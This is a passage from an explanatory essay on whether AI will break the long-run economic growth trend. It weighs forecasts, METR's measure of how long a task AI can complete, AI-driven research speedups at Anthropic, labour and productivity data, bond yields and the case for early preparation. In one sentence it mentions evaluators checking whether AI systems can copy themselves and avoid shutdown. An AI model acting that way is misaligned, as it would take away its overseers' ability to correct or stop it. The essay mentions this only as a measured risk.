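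Clancy, who counts himself among the sceptics, tries to explain this in Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026). He thinks the arguments on both sides are weak, so people are right not to change their minds much. Growth models, including the one by Jones and Tonetti, produce either explosive growth or business as usual, depending on their assumptions. People's views on AI and growth therefore depend mostly on their starting beliefs, which they formed over a lifetime of experience that had almost nothing to do with AI.

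Bayes' rule shows how much the starting point matters. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if a break is coming ÷ its probability if no break is coming)

The superforecaster's 2.5% chance means odds of 1 to 39, and the AI expert's 25% chance means odds of 1 to 3. To reach 50%, the superforecaster needs evidence that is 39 times as likely if a break is coming as if one isn't, while the AI expert needs evidence that is only 3 times as likely.

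| How much likelier the evidence is if a break is coming | Starting from 2.5% | Starting from 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 7% | 50% |
| 10 times | 20% | 77% |
| 39 times | 50% | 93% |

After evidence of the first kind, the expert would think a break as likely as not, while the superforecaster would still think it unlikely. Both would have reasoned correctly, yet their estimates would be further apart in percentage points than before. This helps explain why such debates can seem to move away from agreement.

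Several pieces of weaker evidence can add up to a strong case. Five findings, each twice as likely if a break is coming as if one isn't, would raise the probability of a break from 2.5% to 45%, but only if the findings are independent. Five AI models that do well on similar tests for the same reason count as little more than one finding.

Clancy's explanation fits the experts better than the superforecasters, whose median odds fell by half during the tournament. Weak arguments shouldn't have caused that drop. Perhaps the superforecasters found some of the sceptical arguments strong, or were influenced by seeing what other superforecasters thought. Clancy also admits that his explanation is partly circular, because he judges an argument weak by its failure to persuade.

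The growth record also doesn't justify a figure as low as 2.5% by itself. Spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, 2.5% means a yearly chance of about 1 in 3,100, and 25% means about 1 in 270. The chance of going 150 years without such an event is 95% at the lower rate and 58% at the higher one, so the record favours the superforecasters' figure by a factor of only 1.7. A record of ten thousand years would favour it far more, but only if farmers in 3000 BCE were as likely to set off 15% growth as people who are building AI. To defend 2.5%, a superforecaster needs a further reason, such as weak links or slow adoption, and those are causal arguments.

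### A longer attempt

The institute wondered whether participants had been too busy with other questions to engage properly, so in spring 2023 it recruited 22 people for a closer exchange, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The recruits estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100, so their answers are only indirect evidence about economic forecasts.

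For eight weeks, 11 sceptics and 11 people who were worried about AI read background material, held video calls and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. Each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics' median estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention, not because of anything the sceptics had said.

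Despite the gap between these numbers, both groups thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of thought. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group started from what happened to other large animals after humans arrived. So each group relied on a different set of past cases, and eight weeks of discussion did not change that.

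One of the best questions Rosenberg and colleagues found was whether an organisation such as METR would report that AI systems had dangerous abilities, like copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. They calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents. Near-term economic effects of AI did not look like a strong test either. Still, the sceptics said that real demonstrations would sway them more than theory, so they were open to revising their low estimates.

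Narayanan and Kapoor would object to giving such numbers much weight. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that, unlike most forecasts policymakers see, these probabilities do not come from a validated model or method. They limit this criticism to existential risk. Forecasts of 15% growth by 2100 share part of the problem, because nobody can check them against similar events. But growth forecasters can draw on a long statistical record and well-developed models.

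### Forecasts that assume rapid AI progress

A survey can separate people's views on AI from their views on the economy by asking what would happen if AI advanced quickly. Karger and colleagues did this from October 2025 to February 2026 with 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The economists' median forecast for annual growth rose from 2.5% to 3.5% when they assumed the rapid scenario. For experts more broadly, Karger and colleagues report about 4%.

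The economists were much less certain than these medians suggest. For 2050 in the rapid scenario, their 80% range for yearly growth ran from 1% to 7%. Some thought AI could bring social collapse or war, which would reduce output, and others thought many people would stop working. Growth of 7% would be a clear break with the past. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026) lists the growth rates in Anthropic's three scenarios as 2.4%, 5.4% and 15.4% a year. The economists' range includes the first two, but the third is more than twice its upper end.

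Besides historical base rates, economists named specific obstacles, including ageing populations, trade wars, and the years it takes to build power stations, data centres and robot factories. Respondents whose growth forecasts were in the top fifth tended to expect scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh these obstacles. A few doubted that American GDP would still be a meaningful measure.

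The median economist would raise her growth forecast by only one percentage point even if the rapid scenario were certain. This suggests that better AI models alone wouldn't change her forecast much, because her answer already allows for them. She would need evidence about how much capable AI raises output.

However, a conditional forecast is harder to trust than an ordinary one. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasting systems now match or beat the best people on traditional questions, but that researchers don't yet know how far this success carries over to conditional and other unusual questions. It is also unclear how far human forecasters' success carries over. And if the rapid scenario doesn't occur by 2030, nobody will be able to check whether 3.5% was a good forecast.

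### Who has been right so far

Many people have recently underestimated how fast AI would improve. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a secondhand summary, reports that a 2025 check on the tournament found superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to AI test results that were later achieved. It says the AI experts' estimates were also far too low. Under Bayes' rule, these results would multiply the odds favoring a forecaster who had given them a 50% chance over the superforecasters by about five.

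In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander makes a similar charge, that Pinker, a psychologist, has doubted further progress at each generation of OpenAI's GPT models since 2019. This is an opponent's account of one sceptic, and it proves little about sceptics in general. In earlier booms, people also made the opposite error of expecting too much progress, as Hanson recalls of the 1980s.

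Predictions about work have more often come too early. Gilman recalls in *Arguing with a Techno-Optimist* that Andrew McAfee warned in 2013 of mass unemployment from machine learning. Rich countries later had some of their tightest labour markets on record, and McAfee now says he was wrong. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton advised hospitals to stop training radiologists, and Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, expected truck drivers to become obsolete soon, but people still do both jobs.

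More recent predictions have run into the same problem. In Mounk's 2026 interview *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, says almost everyone expected AI to decimate translators, yet official statistics show no drop in their work. They also show little change for customer service agents and no large drop for programmers. National totals could hide a fall in hiring of young workers. Garicano still expects AI to have an effect as large as the Industrial Revolution's and to speed up growth, though not by as much as Silicon Valley predicts.

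These forecasts are about jobs, not explosive growth. They were chosen because they failed, and some may yet come true. But they show a recurring mistake, in which forecasters see a machine do the most impressive part of a job and assume that employers will soon stop hiring people to do the rest.

The two records call for different corrections, which is easier to see if we split the forecast in two:

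chance of a break = chance of very capable AI × chance of a break if it arrives

In 2023 Besiroglu put the chance of AI that matches people across the board at about 80% this century. If such AI arrives, he puts the chance of explosive growth at 65%, and Clancy puts it at 10 to 20%. Multiplying by 80% gives a 52% chance of explosive growth that begins with such AI using Besiroglu's estimate, and 8 to 16% using Clancy's. Sceptics who have repeatedly underestimated AI should raise their estimate of the chance of AI that matches people. The failed predictions about jobs are a reason to expect longer delays between capable AI and its economic effects. Such delays lower the chance that this AI leads to explosive growth much more over ten years than over a century.

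## Signals that would distinguish a break from the trend

If AI is going to break the growth trend, its effects should appear in roughly this order. AI systems first learn to do longer and messier tasks. AI companies then speed up their own research, other firms produce more with the same staff, and employers hire fewer people for work that AI can do. Faster growth in output per person comes last. Bond prices could move at any point, because investors can act on what they expect.

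Early signals may come years before late ones, but they are easier to misread. A signal is useful only if the two sides would have predicted different results. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI methods to keep improving and still forecast slow economic change, so one more high test score is weak evidence about who is right.

### Longer tasks and higher scores

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI model completes half the time. It was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and recent estimates of the doubling time are near four months.

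Both sides can accept a rising horizon. Someone who expects the economic trend to continue would predict that the gains stay concentrated in work a computer can check, such as code that must pass a test, while someone who expects a break would predict that they spread to work that depends on judgement.

In a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities kept improving exponentially, but that models were weaker at judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review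 that this did not surprise him.

These results are closer to what defenders of the trend expect. But they come from a few tasks at one moment, and how quickly models improve at those tasks matters more.

The time horizon is also an uneven scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. AI systems passed through the easy range in the two years between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so some of the growth in that period came from the uneven scale. The twelvefold rise in the following year was through the harder range, so the uneven scale doesn't account for it.

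In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam objects that AI can complete much longer tasks in tests than in real work. He uses data that OpenAI and Google released about AI use within the two companies. From June to October 2026, the length of the real research tasks that AI completed at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. The history of electric motors would lead us to expect such a gap. However, the data cover only a few months and depend on which tasks employees chose to hand over. OpenAI also reported the figures itself.

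Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. The best model scored 150 in August 2025 and 167 in September 2026. That is a rise of about 16 points a year, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch found a clear acceleration in 2024, but its index shows little sign of another since. Nobody knows how much economic value a point represents, and the index mostly covers released models, which may lag behind the ones companies use internally.

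### Research inside AI companies

If AI speeds up AI research and the feedback is strong, the pace of progress should keep rising, but it should rise once and then level off if AI is a useful tool like earlier software. Anthropic has published more on this than other companies, though most of its figures are self-reported. It says that its AI model, Claude, led under 1% of the company's research and development work in February 2026 and 26% in August, based on ratings by its own models.

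Anthropic also said in August that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of its report was less definite. The central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated from one of Anthropic's indicators that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

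METR published this review alongside a longer investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks studying internal data and interviewing employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

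| Measure | Reading | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's research led by Claude | 26% in August 2026 | Anthropic, with its own models as raters |
| Productivity of staff using the best internal model | about 12 times normal | Anthropic employees, in informal polls |
| Pace of improvement at Anthropic since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier pace | METR, from Anthropic's data |
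| The same measure for all AI developers | 1.4 times the earlier pace | METR |

The 1.9 figure is based on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other reasonable analyses of the data gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. It is also the source for the lower figure of 1.4, which might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to tests than its rivals do.

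Much of the evidence for acceleration comes from models that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at released models could see steady progress with a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview. He thinks the evidence from internal models rules out that reading. If he is right, outsiders who follow only public products will learn about an acceleration late.

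METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused it. Taken literally, that means AI alone raised the pace about 1.7-fold. The gains for individuals could still be much larger. If AI made 45% of research work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, research overall would speed up 1.7-fold. But METR considered the employees' answers very weak evidence, so the match may be a coincidence.

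Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists other reasons METR gave for caution. The index measures work that is easy to check, which may exaggerate real improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But automating more of the research could speed it up further. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next year, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and was not confident.

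Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that publishing it would show other companies how to go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it is hard to tell by how much, according to his statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

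Anthropic also has an incentive to look fast, because it is about to sell shares, and an incentive to appear to be below its safety threshold. METR thought the public August report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

The finding that the pace doubled is better evidence for a break than any test score, because simply extending the old trend in AI would not have predicted it. However, the finding covers only one year at one company. If the pace reached three or four times the old one by late 2027, without a matching increase in staff or computing power, it would be hard to explain as a one-off gain from better tools. A pace that stayed at about twice the old one would fit the trend view.

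### What programmers finish

AI should affect programming at other firms before it affects their other work. In one study, programmers' pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code, reached 2.09 times their baseline. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) also looked at later stages and found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

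Coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases 1.3 times as frequent, which is what the weak-link model would lead us to expect. If coding took up 36% of the effort behind a release and nothing else changed, that speedup would raise the number of releases by 30%. People would still have to decide what to build, review the code, test it with users and fix what went wrong.

Someone who expects the trend to continue would predict that the gap between code and releases lasts for years, while someone who expects a break would predict that it closes as AI takes over reviewing and testing. The ratio of releases to code is therefore more informative than either number alone.

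Even releases are an imperfect measure of output. A programmer with an AI assistant may split the same work into more pull requests, or publish small programs that nobody needs. The lack of extra downloads suggests that some of this is happening, but downloads would also lag if users needed time to find the new software. Firms that adopt AI early may also differ from the rest, for example by having better programmers.

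### Young workers in exposed jobs

If AI replaces labour in general, employment should fall first in the jobs it does best and then in the jobs that displaced workers move to. If AI resembles earlier machines, some occupations should shrink while others grow, at about the same pace as in past decades.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They also found no widespread displacement of workers. Employers may find it easier to stop hiring beginners than to dismiss experienced people, and AI may be better at tasks that beginners learn from books than at those people learn on the job.

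The 19% is a relative gap in employment between exposed jobs and other jobs, not the share of jobs lost. If employment fell by 10% in exposed jobs and rose by 11% in the others, the gap would be 19%, even though about half of it came from growth in the other jobs. The workers involved are also a small group. If they made up 2% of the workforce, a 19% shortfall would equal about 0.4% of all jobs, which would be nearly invisible in national figures.

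Other causes could produce the same pattern. Technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, and higher interest rates after 2022 affected some of the same employers. Firms may also have moved junior programming work abroad. A study by Wu found no effect of AI on employment. Whether an effect of this size appears can depend on how researchers define exposure and choose comparison groups, so the gap may still be real despite the null result, but it is not yet a secure finding.

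If pandemic hiring explains the gap for beginners, the gap should stop growing once firms have finished adjusting. If AI explains it, the gap should keep growing, spread to older workers, and be widest in the firms that use AI most. The spread to older workers would be the better sign of a break, because a permanent gap for beginners could be serious for them without changing the growth trend.

National figures show a weak labour market but no collapse. Infokava's *Ринок праці США несподівано просів* (2026) reports that the United States lost 6,000 jobs in November 2026, well within the margin of error, and that unemployment was 4.0%. Employers had added about 71,000 jobs a month during the year, compared with about 10,000 a month in 2025. Yet 28% of unemployed people had been out of work for at least 27 weeks, which the research group Indeed Hiring Lab estimates is the highest share since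 1950 outside a recession. People could cite this long-term unemployment as a sign of AI's effects, or cite the other figures as a reason to doubt them.

Early job figures are also unreliable. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that employers added 60,000 jobs in September 2026 and later cut the estimate to 3,000.

### Output and productivity

A break in the growth trend must eventually show up in output. The latest US figure looks strong, with GDP growing at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second (Bureau of Economic Analysis, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026). Adding up incomes instead of production gives a similar 4.4%.

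An annual rate shows how much output would grow if one quarter's growth continued for a year, so 4.3% means that output rose by about 1.1% in three months. These rates vary widely between quarters. A chart in Brown (2026), *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, gives growth of 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025, 4% in the second and 0.2% in the fourth. Revisions can also be large. The agency's first estimate for the third quarter of 2026 was 3.4%, so a single revision added 0.9 percentage points.

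Productivity is a better test than GDP because it leaves out growth that comes from people working more hours. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that output per hour in American business outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the same quarter. Output grew by 3.7% and hours by only 0.1%, which is what we would see if machines were doing more of the work. But over the full year, productivity rose by 2.1%, slightly less than its average since 1947.

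| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
| 2023 | 2.0% |
| 2024 | 3.2% |
| 2025 | 2.3% |

Productivity growth is clearly faster than in the decade before the pandemic, but it is not unusual compared with the whole period since 1947. AI can't explain all of the improvement, because the table's recent period begins three years before ChatGPT was released.

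The 3.6% estimate of quarterly productivity growth will probably rise when the agency revises it, because it used the first estimate of GDP, which has since been revised up. If the whole GDP revision came from the businesses in this measure, which produce about 76% of output, quarterly productivity growth would be about 4.8%. Growth for the full year would rise to only about 2.4%.

Data centre construction makes these numbers harder to interpret. GDP includes a new data centre when it is built, whether or not the AI inside ever earns anything, so a construction boom would raise GDP for a while even if AI disappointed. But statisticians subtract imports, so a $10 billion data centre with $6 billion of foreign equipment adds only $4 billion to GDP. In Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), the economist James Hamilton notes that AI investment made a big contribution to growth in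 the first estimate but a more modest one after subtracting imports. Most of the improvement over the previous quarter came from firms adding to their stocks of unsold goods.

The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a measure of TFP that avoids some of these problems by removing the effect of changes in how intensively firms use their workers and machines. In a boom, a factory can raise output per hour by running its existing machines for longer, which raises ordinary TFP without any improvement in technology. If AI is changing the trend, growth in adjusted TFP should rise and stay high after the construction boom ends. If the boom itself explains the recent growth, output should fall back towards its old path while adjusted TFP keeps growing at about its usual rate. The adjustment relies on indirect evidence of how intensively firms use their workers and machines, and it doesn't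 correct for the hidden investment behind the productivity J-curve, so one good year in this series would also be weak evidence of a break.

### How long a break could stay hidden

Growth varies from year to year even when the trend is constant, so a new trend takes time to detect. Suppose yearly growth typically differs from its average by 1.3 percentage points, its standard deviation. The average of *n* years then has a typical error of 1.3/√*n*. If we want the jump in growth to be at least twice that error before calling it a break,

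jump ≥ 2 × standard deviation / √*n*

and rearranging gives the number of years needed:

*n* ≈ (2 × standard deviation / jump)²

| Permanent rise in yearly growth | Years needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 676 |
| 0.5 points | 27 |
| 1 point | 7 |
| 1.5 points | 3 |
| 2 points | 2 |
| 8 points | less than 1 |

The economists in Cunningham's collection mostly expect AI to add between 0.1 and 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. National growth figures could confirm an increase at the top of that range within a few years, but in practice could never confirm one at the bottom. A rise in annual growth from 2% to 10% would be obvious almost at once.

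These waiting times are optimistic. Even after the calculated number of years, a real jump would fail the test about half the time, because random variation is as likely to shrink the measured jump as to enlarge it. Detecting it about five times in six would require a jump three times the typical error, which takes 2.25 times as long, or about four years for a 2-point jump and 61 for a half-point jump. The standard deviation of 1.3 points is also only an illustration. If it were 2 points, the original test would take 4 years for the larger jump and 64 for the smaller. And AI may raise growth gradually, whereas the formula is for a sudden and lasting jump that begins on a known date.

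Productivity growth since 2019 has been 0.7 percentage points faster than in the previous period. With the same standard deviation, it would take about 14 years to confirm a difference that small, and fewer than seven have passed. So the absence of a visible break is good evidence that explosive growth has not begun, but very weak evidence against a rise of half a point.

### What interest rates could reveal

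Financial markets might provide an earlier signal, because investors have money at stake in the future. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that if investors expected rapid growth from AI, long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after subtracting inflation, would be high. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. A standard equation for this is

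*r* = ρ + γ · *g*

Here *r* (not the return to research effort) is the real interest rate and *g* is expected growth in consumption per person. The constant ρ measures how much people prefer spending now to spending later, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer. If ρ is 1% and γ is 1, expected growth of 2% implies a real rate of 3%, and expected growth of 30% implies a real rate of 31%.

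Chow and his co-authors pointed out that expecting a catastrophe would also raise interest rates, since people who expect to die soon have little reason to save. They concluded from the low rates of early 2023 that investors did not expect AI to transform the world within a few decades, for better or worse.

The argument works against near-certain predictions of explosive growth, but low rates are compatible with a substantial chance of it. Consider a bond that pays one dollar, adjusted for inflation, after *T* years. If growth explodes before then, the owner will be so rich that the dollar is worth almost nothing to her. If the chance of that is *p*, she will pay only 1 − *p* of the usual price, and the bond's yearly yield rises by

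−ln(1 − *p*)/*T*

The same formula holds if *p* is the chance of extinction, because nobody would be left to spend the dollar.

| Chance of explosive growth or extinction before the bond pays | Rise in the yield of a 10-year bond | Rise in the yield of a 30-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.3 points | 0.1 points |
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 2.9 points | 1.0 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

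If investors thought there was a 10% chance of explosive growth within 30 years, the 30-year yield would rise by less than half a percentage point, which is hard to distinguish from the effects of the many other things that move interest rates. So we can't tell from long-term bond yields whether investors agree with the median superforecaster or are several times more worried.

Interest rates can also be a misleading measure of expected growth for other reasons. People who fear that AI will take their jobs may save more, which lowers rates. Investors who expect rapid growth may prefer to buy shares in AI companies, and those who bet on higher rates can lose money for years before they are proved right. Most investors may also not have thought carefully about explosive growth, in which case low rates reflect that oversight. Rates could also rise without any explosive growth if AI companies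 borrow heavily to build data centres.

The right series to watch is the yield on long-dated, inflation-protected government bonds. The Federal Reserve's short-term rate, which is the usual subject of interest-rate news, is a poor substitute. Daily Sabah's *US economy grows at 3.4% in Q3, beating estimates* (2026) reports that the Fed raised this rate in September 2026 for the first time in three years. In early December, markets expected another increase, to between 4.00 and 4.25%. With inflation at 3.8% in October, that would be a real short-term rate of less than half a percent. The Fed was responding to inflation, which a war with Iran had worsened by raising energy prices, so neither the increase nor the low real rate provides much evidence about AI.

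### Stated tests and bets

Several people in this dispute have said in advance what would count as evidence, which makes it harder for them to explain away the result.

Hanson told AI Impacts in 2019 that examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance could change his view of intelligence. He also wanted someone to track the automation of American jobs over time. Tracking job automation would address the dispute directly, but the surveys update slowly and raters' standards drift. METR's horizon has mostly risen along a smooth curve, as Hanson would expect if innovation consists of many small improvements. But a curve that doubles every four months could reach human ability quickly without any single innovation causing a large jump, so Hanson could be wrong about how long human-level AI will take even if he is right about how innovation works.

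In the same interview, Hanson said he would be "very surprised" to find anyone with broad experience of AI research who thought the field was almost there. OpenAI now says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028. That is close to the view he did not expect to find, though OpenAI sells AI and is not the disinterested expert he had in mind.

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the Yale economist William Nordhaus proposed tests for whether computers were about to take over production and make growth accelerate without limit. If they were, productivity growth should be speeding up, capital should be earning a rising share of income, and computers and software should be making up a growing share of all capital. The data failed most of these tests. The trends that did point toward a singularity were so slow that he put any such event about a century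 or more away.

One of his indicators has since moved further. Workers received 53.0% of US nonfarm business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, so the owners of capital received a larger share. The productivity test is still not met, because productivity growth over the past seven years equals its long-run average. A low labour share can also result from weak competition between firms or from workers' loss of bargaining power. It would be much stronger evidence of a break if productivity growth also rose for a sustained period, because those causes would not be expected to produce both.

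In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, so a break from the trend would be obvious by the time anyone could check the prediction. Its outcome would distinguish a fast but visible acceleration from a sudden one. If growth switched to a new era as rapidly as Hanson forecasts, output could easily double within a year without first doubling over four.

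Moll's bet that growth will not reach 15% in any year up to 2033 will be settled sooner. It is a fair test of the boldest predictions, but a win for Moll would not show that the trend had held. He would also win if growth averaged 10% from 2028 onwards, which would be the largest break from trend in the history of the leading economy.

Two people who disagree about the trend itself would need a lower threshold. They could bet on whether growth in American output per person will average more than 3% a year from 2027 to 2033. With a standard deviation of 1.3 points in annual growth, a seven-year average has a typical error of about 0.5 points. Chance would therefore put the average on the wrong side of 3% only about once in fifty times, whether the trend had held at 2% or AI had raised it to 4%.

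## Whether an unlikely break may be ignored in making decisions

A homeowner can be almost certain that her house won't burn down this year and still be right to insure it. Someone who thinks a break in the growth trend unlikely is in a similar position, and has to compare what preparation costs with what it could save. Preparing is worthwhile when

*p* · *L* > *C*

Here *p* is the probability of a break, *L* is the loss that preparation would avoid if a break came, and *C* is the cost of preparing. *L* is usually much smaller than the total damage. If sudden job loss cost workers $5 trillion and a retraining programme would save them $100 billion of that, *L* would be $100 billion.

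In an example with invented figures, a plan for paying benefits faster costs $2 billion and would avoid $500 billion of losses, while a large income scheme costs $300 billion and would avoid $2 trillion.

| Probability of a break | Cheap measure: expected saving minus cost | Costly measure: expected saving minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | +$3 billion | −$280 billion |
| 6% | +$28 billion | −$180 billion |
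| 25% | +$123 billion | +$200 billion |

The lowest probability that justifies a measure is *C*/*L*, which is 0.4% for the cheap one and 15% for the costly one. (The 6% is the base rate calculated earlier for breaks of every size, so the chance of one that would cause these losses is lower.)

The rule is easy to abuse, because *L* is a guess. If someone claimed that the $300 billion scheme would avoid losses of $300 trillion, a probability of 0.1% would be enough to justify it. As a safeguard, Hanson suggested in his interview with AI Impacts that people first divide their attention among possible futures roughly in proportion to probability, then adjust for extreme consequences only tentatively, because they can't know how extreme a future is until they have explored it.

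### Reasons to wait

Hanson favours waiting partly because people will have more knowledge and resources later. In the same interview, he said that work done far in advance is usually too abstract to be useful, and imagined asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war or invasions of privacy by the police. Engineers do look for failures that have never happened, for instance in nuclear plants, but they work from a particular design.

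Economic policy made too early can also be designed for the wrong technology. In a policy framework for AI's effects on work, Anthropic (2026) warns that some measures suited to a temporary shock could make matters worse if demand for human labour fell permanently. These measures would tie income more closely to employment just when people needed income from elsewhere.

Hanson didn't object to a hundred researchers working on AI risk, and said the right number was never zero. He was more concerned that the subject occupied so many of the few people who think seriously about the future that other possible futures went unexplored.

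He also worried about false alarms. Enthusiasts have announced for 50 years that the time for space colonisation has come, so people may not believe them when it does. This loss of trust belongs in *C*. Suppose a false alarm today made governments 10 percentage points less likely to respond to a real one. If a later break had a 25% chance and responding to it would save $2 trillion, the false alarm would have an expected cost of $50 billion.

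AI companies already run this risk. Fortune (2026) contrasts two statements from Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that lasting job loss might be intrinsic to AI, while its economist, Peter McCrory, found that AI had not yet had a significant effect on the American labour market, where unemployment was 4.2% at the time. The statements are compatible because Amodei's is about the future, but people who remember only his warning may discount the next one. Hanson advised saying that a pipe could break and needs fixing, not that it will break soon. That way, an engineer keeps her credibility if the pipe holds.

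### When waiting stops being worthwhile

Waiting can save us from paying for preparation we turn out not to need. If the chance of a break is 25%, adopting the costly measure now has an expected net gain of $200 billion. If we could instead wait a year, learn for certain whether a break was coming, and still prepare in time, we would spend the $300 billion only if we needed to. The expected gain would then be 0.25 × ($2,000 billion − $300 billion), or $425 billion.

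That advantage shrinks if late preparation works less well, and preparing now becomes better if late preparation would avoid less than 55% of the loss. For the cheap measure at a 6% probability, waiting is better only if late preparation avoids at least about 94% of the loss, because postponing a $2 billion expense saves little. So it can make sense to delay a costly measure and adopt a cheap one immediately, whatever one thinks about the trend.

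There may also be little warning of a break. Output statistics can take years to confirm a moderate one, and some policy responses take years to build. According to Anthropic, many American states still pay unemployment benefits through old computer systems that took months to deliver emergency extensions in the pandemic. In its framework, Anthropic also proposes giving every American an investment account, and says this must start before disruption is visible because the money needs time to grow. At a 5% return, $1,000 becomes about $2,650 in 20 years but only $1,280 in five.

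A fast change in AI itself would leave even less time. Chan and colleagues warn that it may be too late to act once an intelligence explosion begins. They want governments to find out beforehand how far AI companies have automated their research, develop ways to constrain an explosion, and prepare to adapt to its effects. Better AI might make some preparation easier later, and MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, consider which problems people could leave to superintelligent systems. They treat challenges that arise early and opportunities that close early as separate cases.

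Hanson thinks it improbable that AI will appear suddenly and that nobody will be able to influence it afterwards, but he accepts this logic for that scenario. In his growth model, however, the transition to the next era takes no more than five years. That might be enough time to pass a law, but not to build savings.

Even in 2019, Hanson suggested that it might be time to build a tracking system so that people would know when to start preparing. He has since gone further in a post on Overcoming Bias. Although he expects AI to take decades to have a large economic effect, he recommends monitoring growth and employment, insuring people against sudden mass job loss, and adding legal liability for damage by self-improving AI. So he does not think we should ignore the possibility of a break, and he wants measures that would make sense whether or not his forecast is right.

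### Insurance against mass job loss

Hanson describes the insurance in *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance*. Someone defines the event, perhaps as a fall in the labour force participation rate from above 35% to below 10% within ten years, by a stated date. A seller then buys shares in global funds of stocks, bonds and property, and splits each share into two certificates, one that becomes the share if the event happens and one that becomes the share if it doesn't. Workers buy the first kind and investors buy the second.

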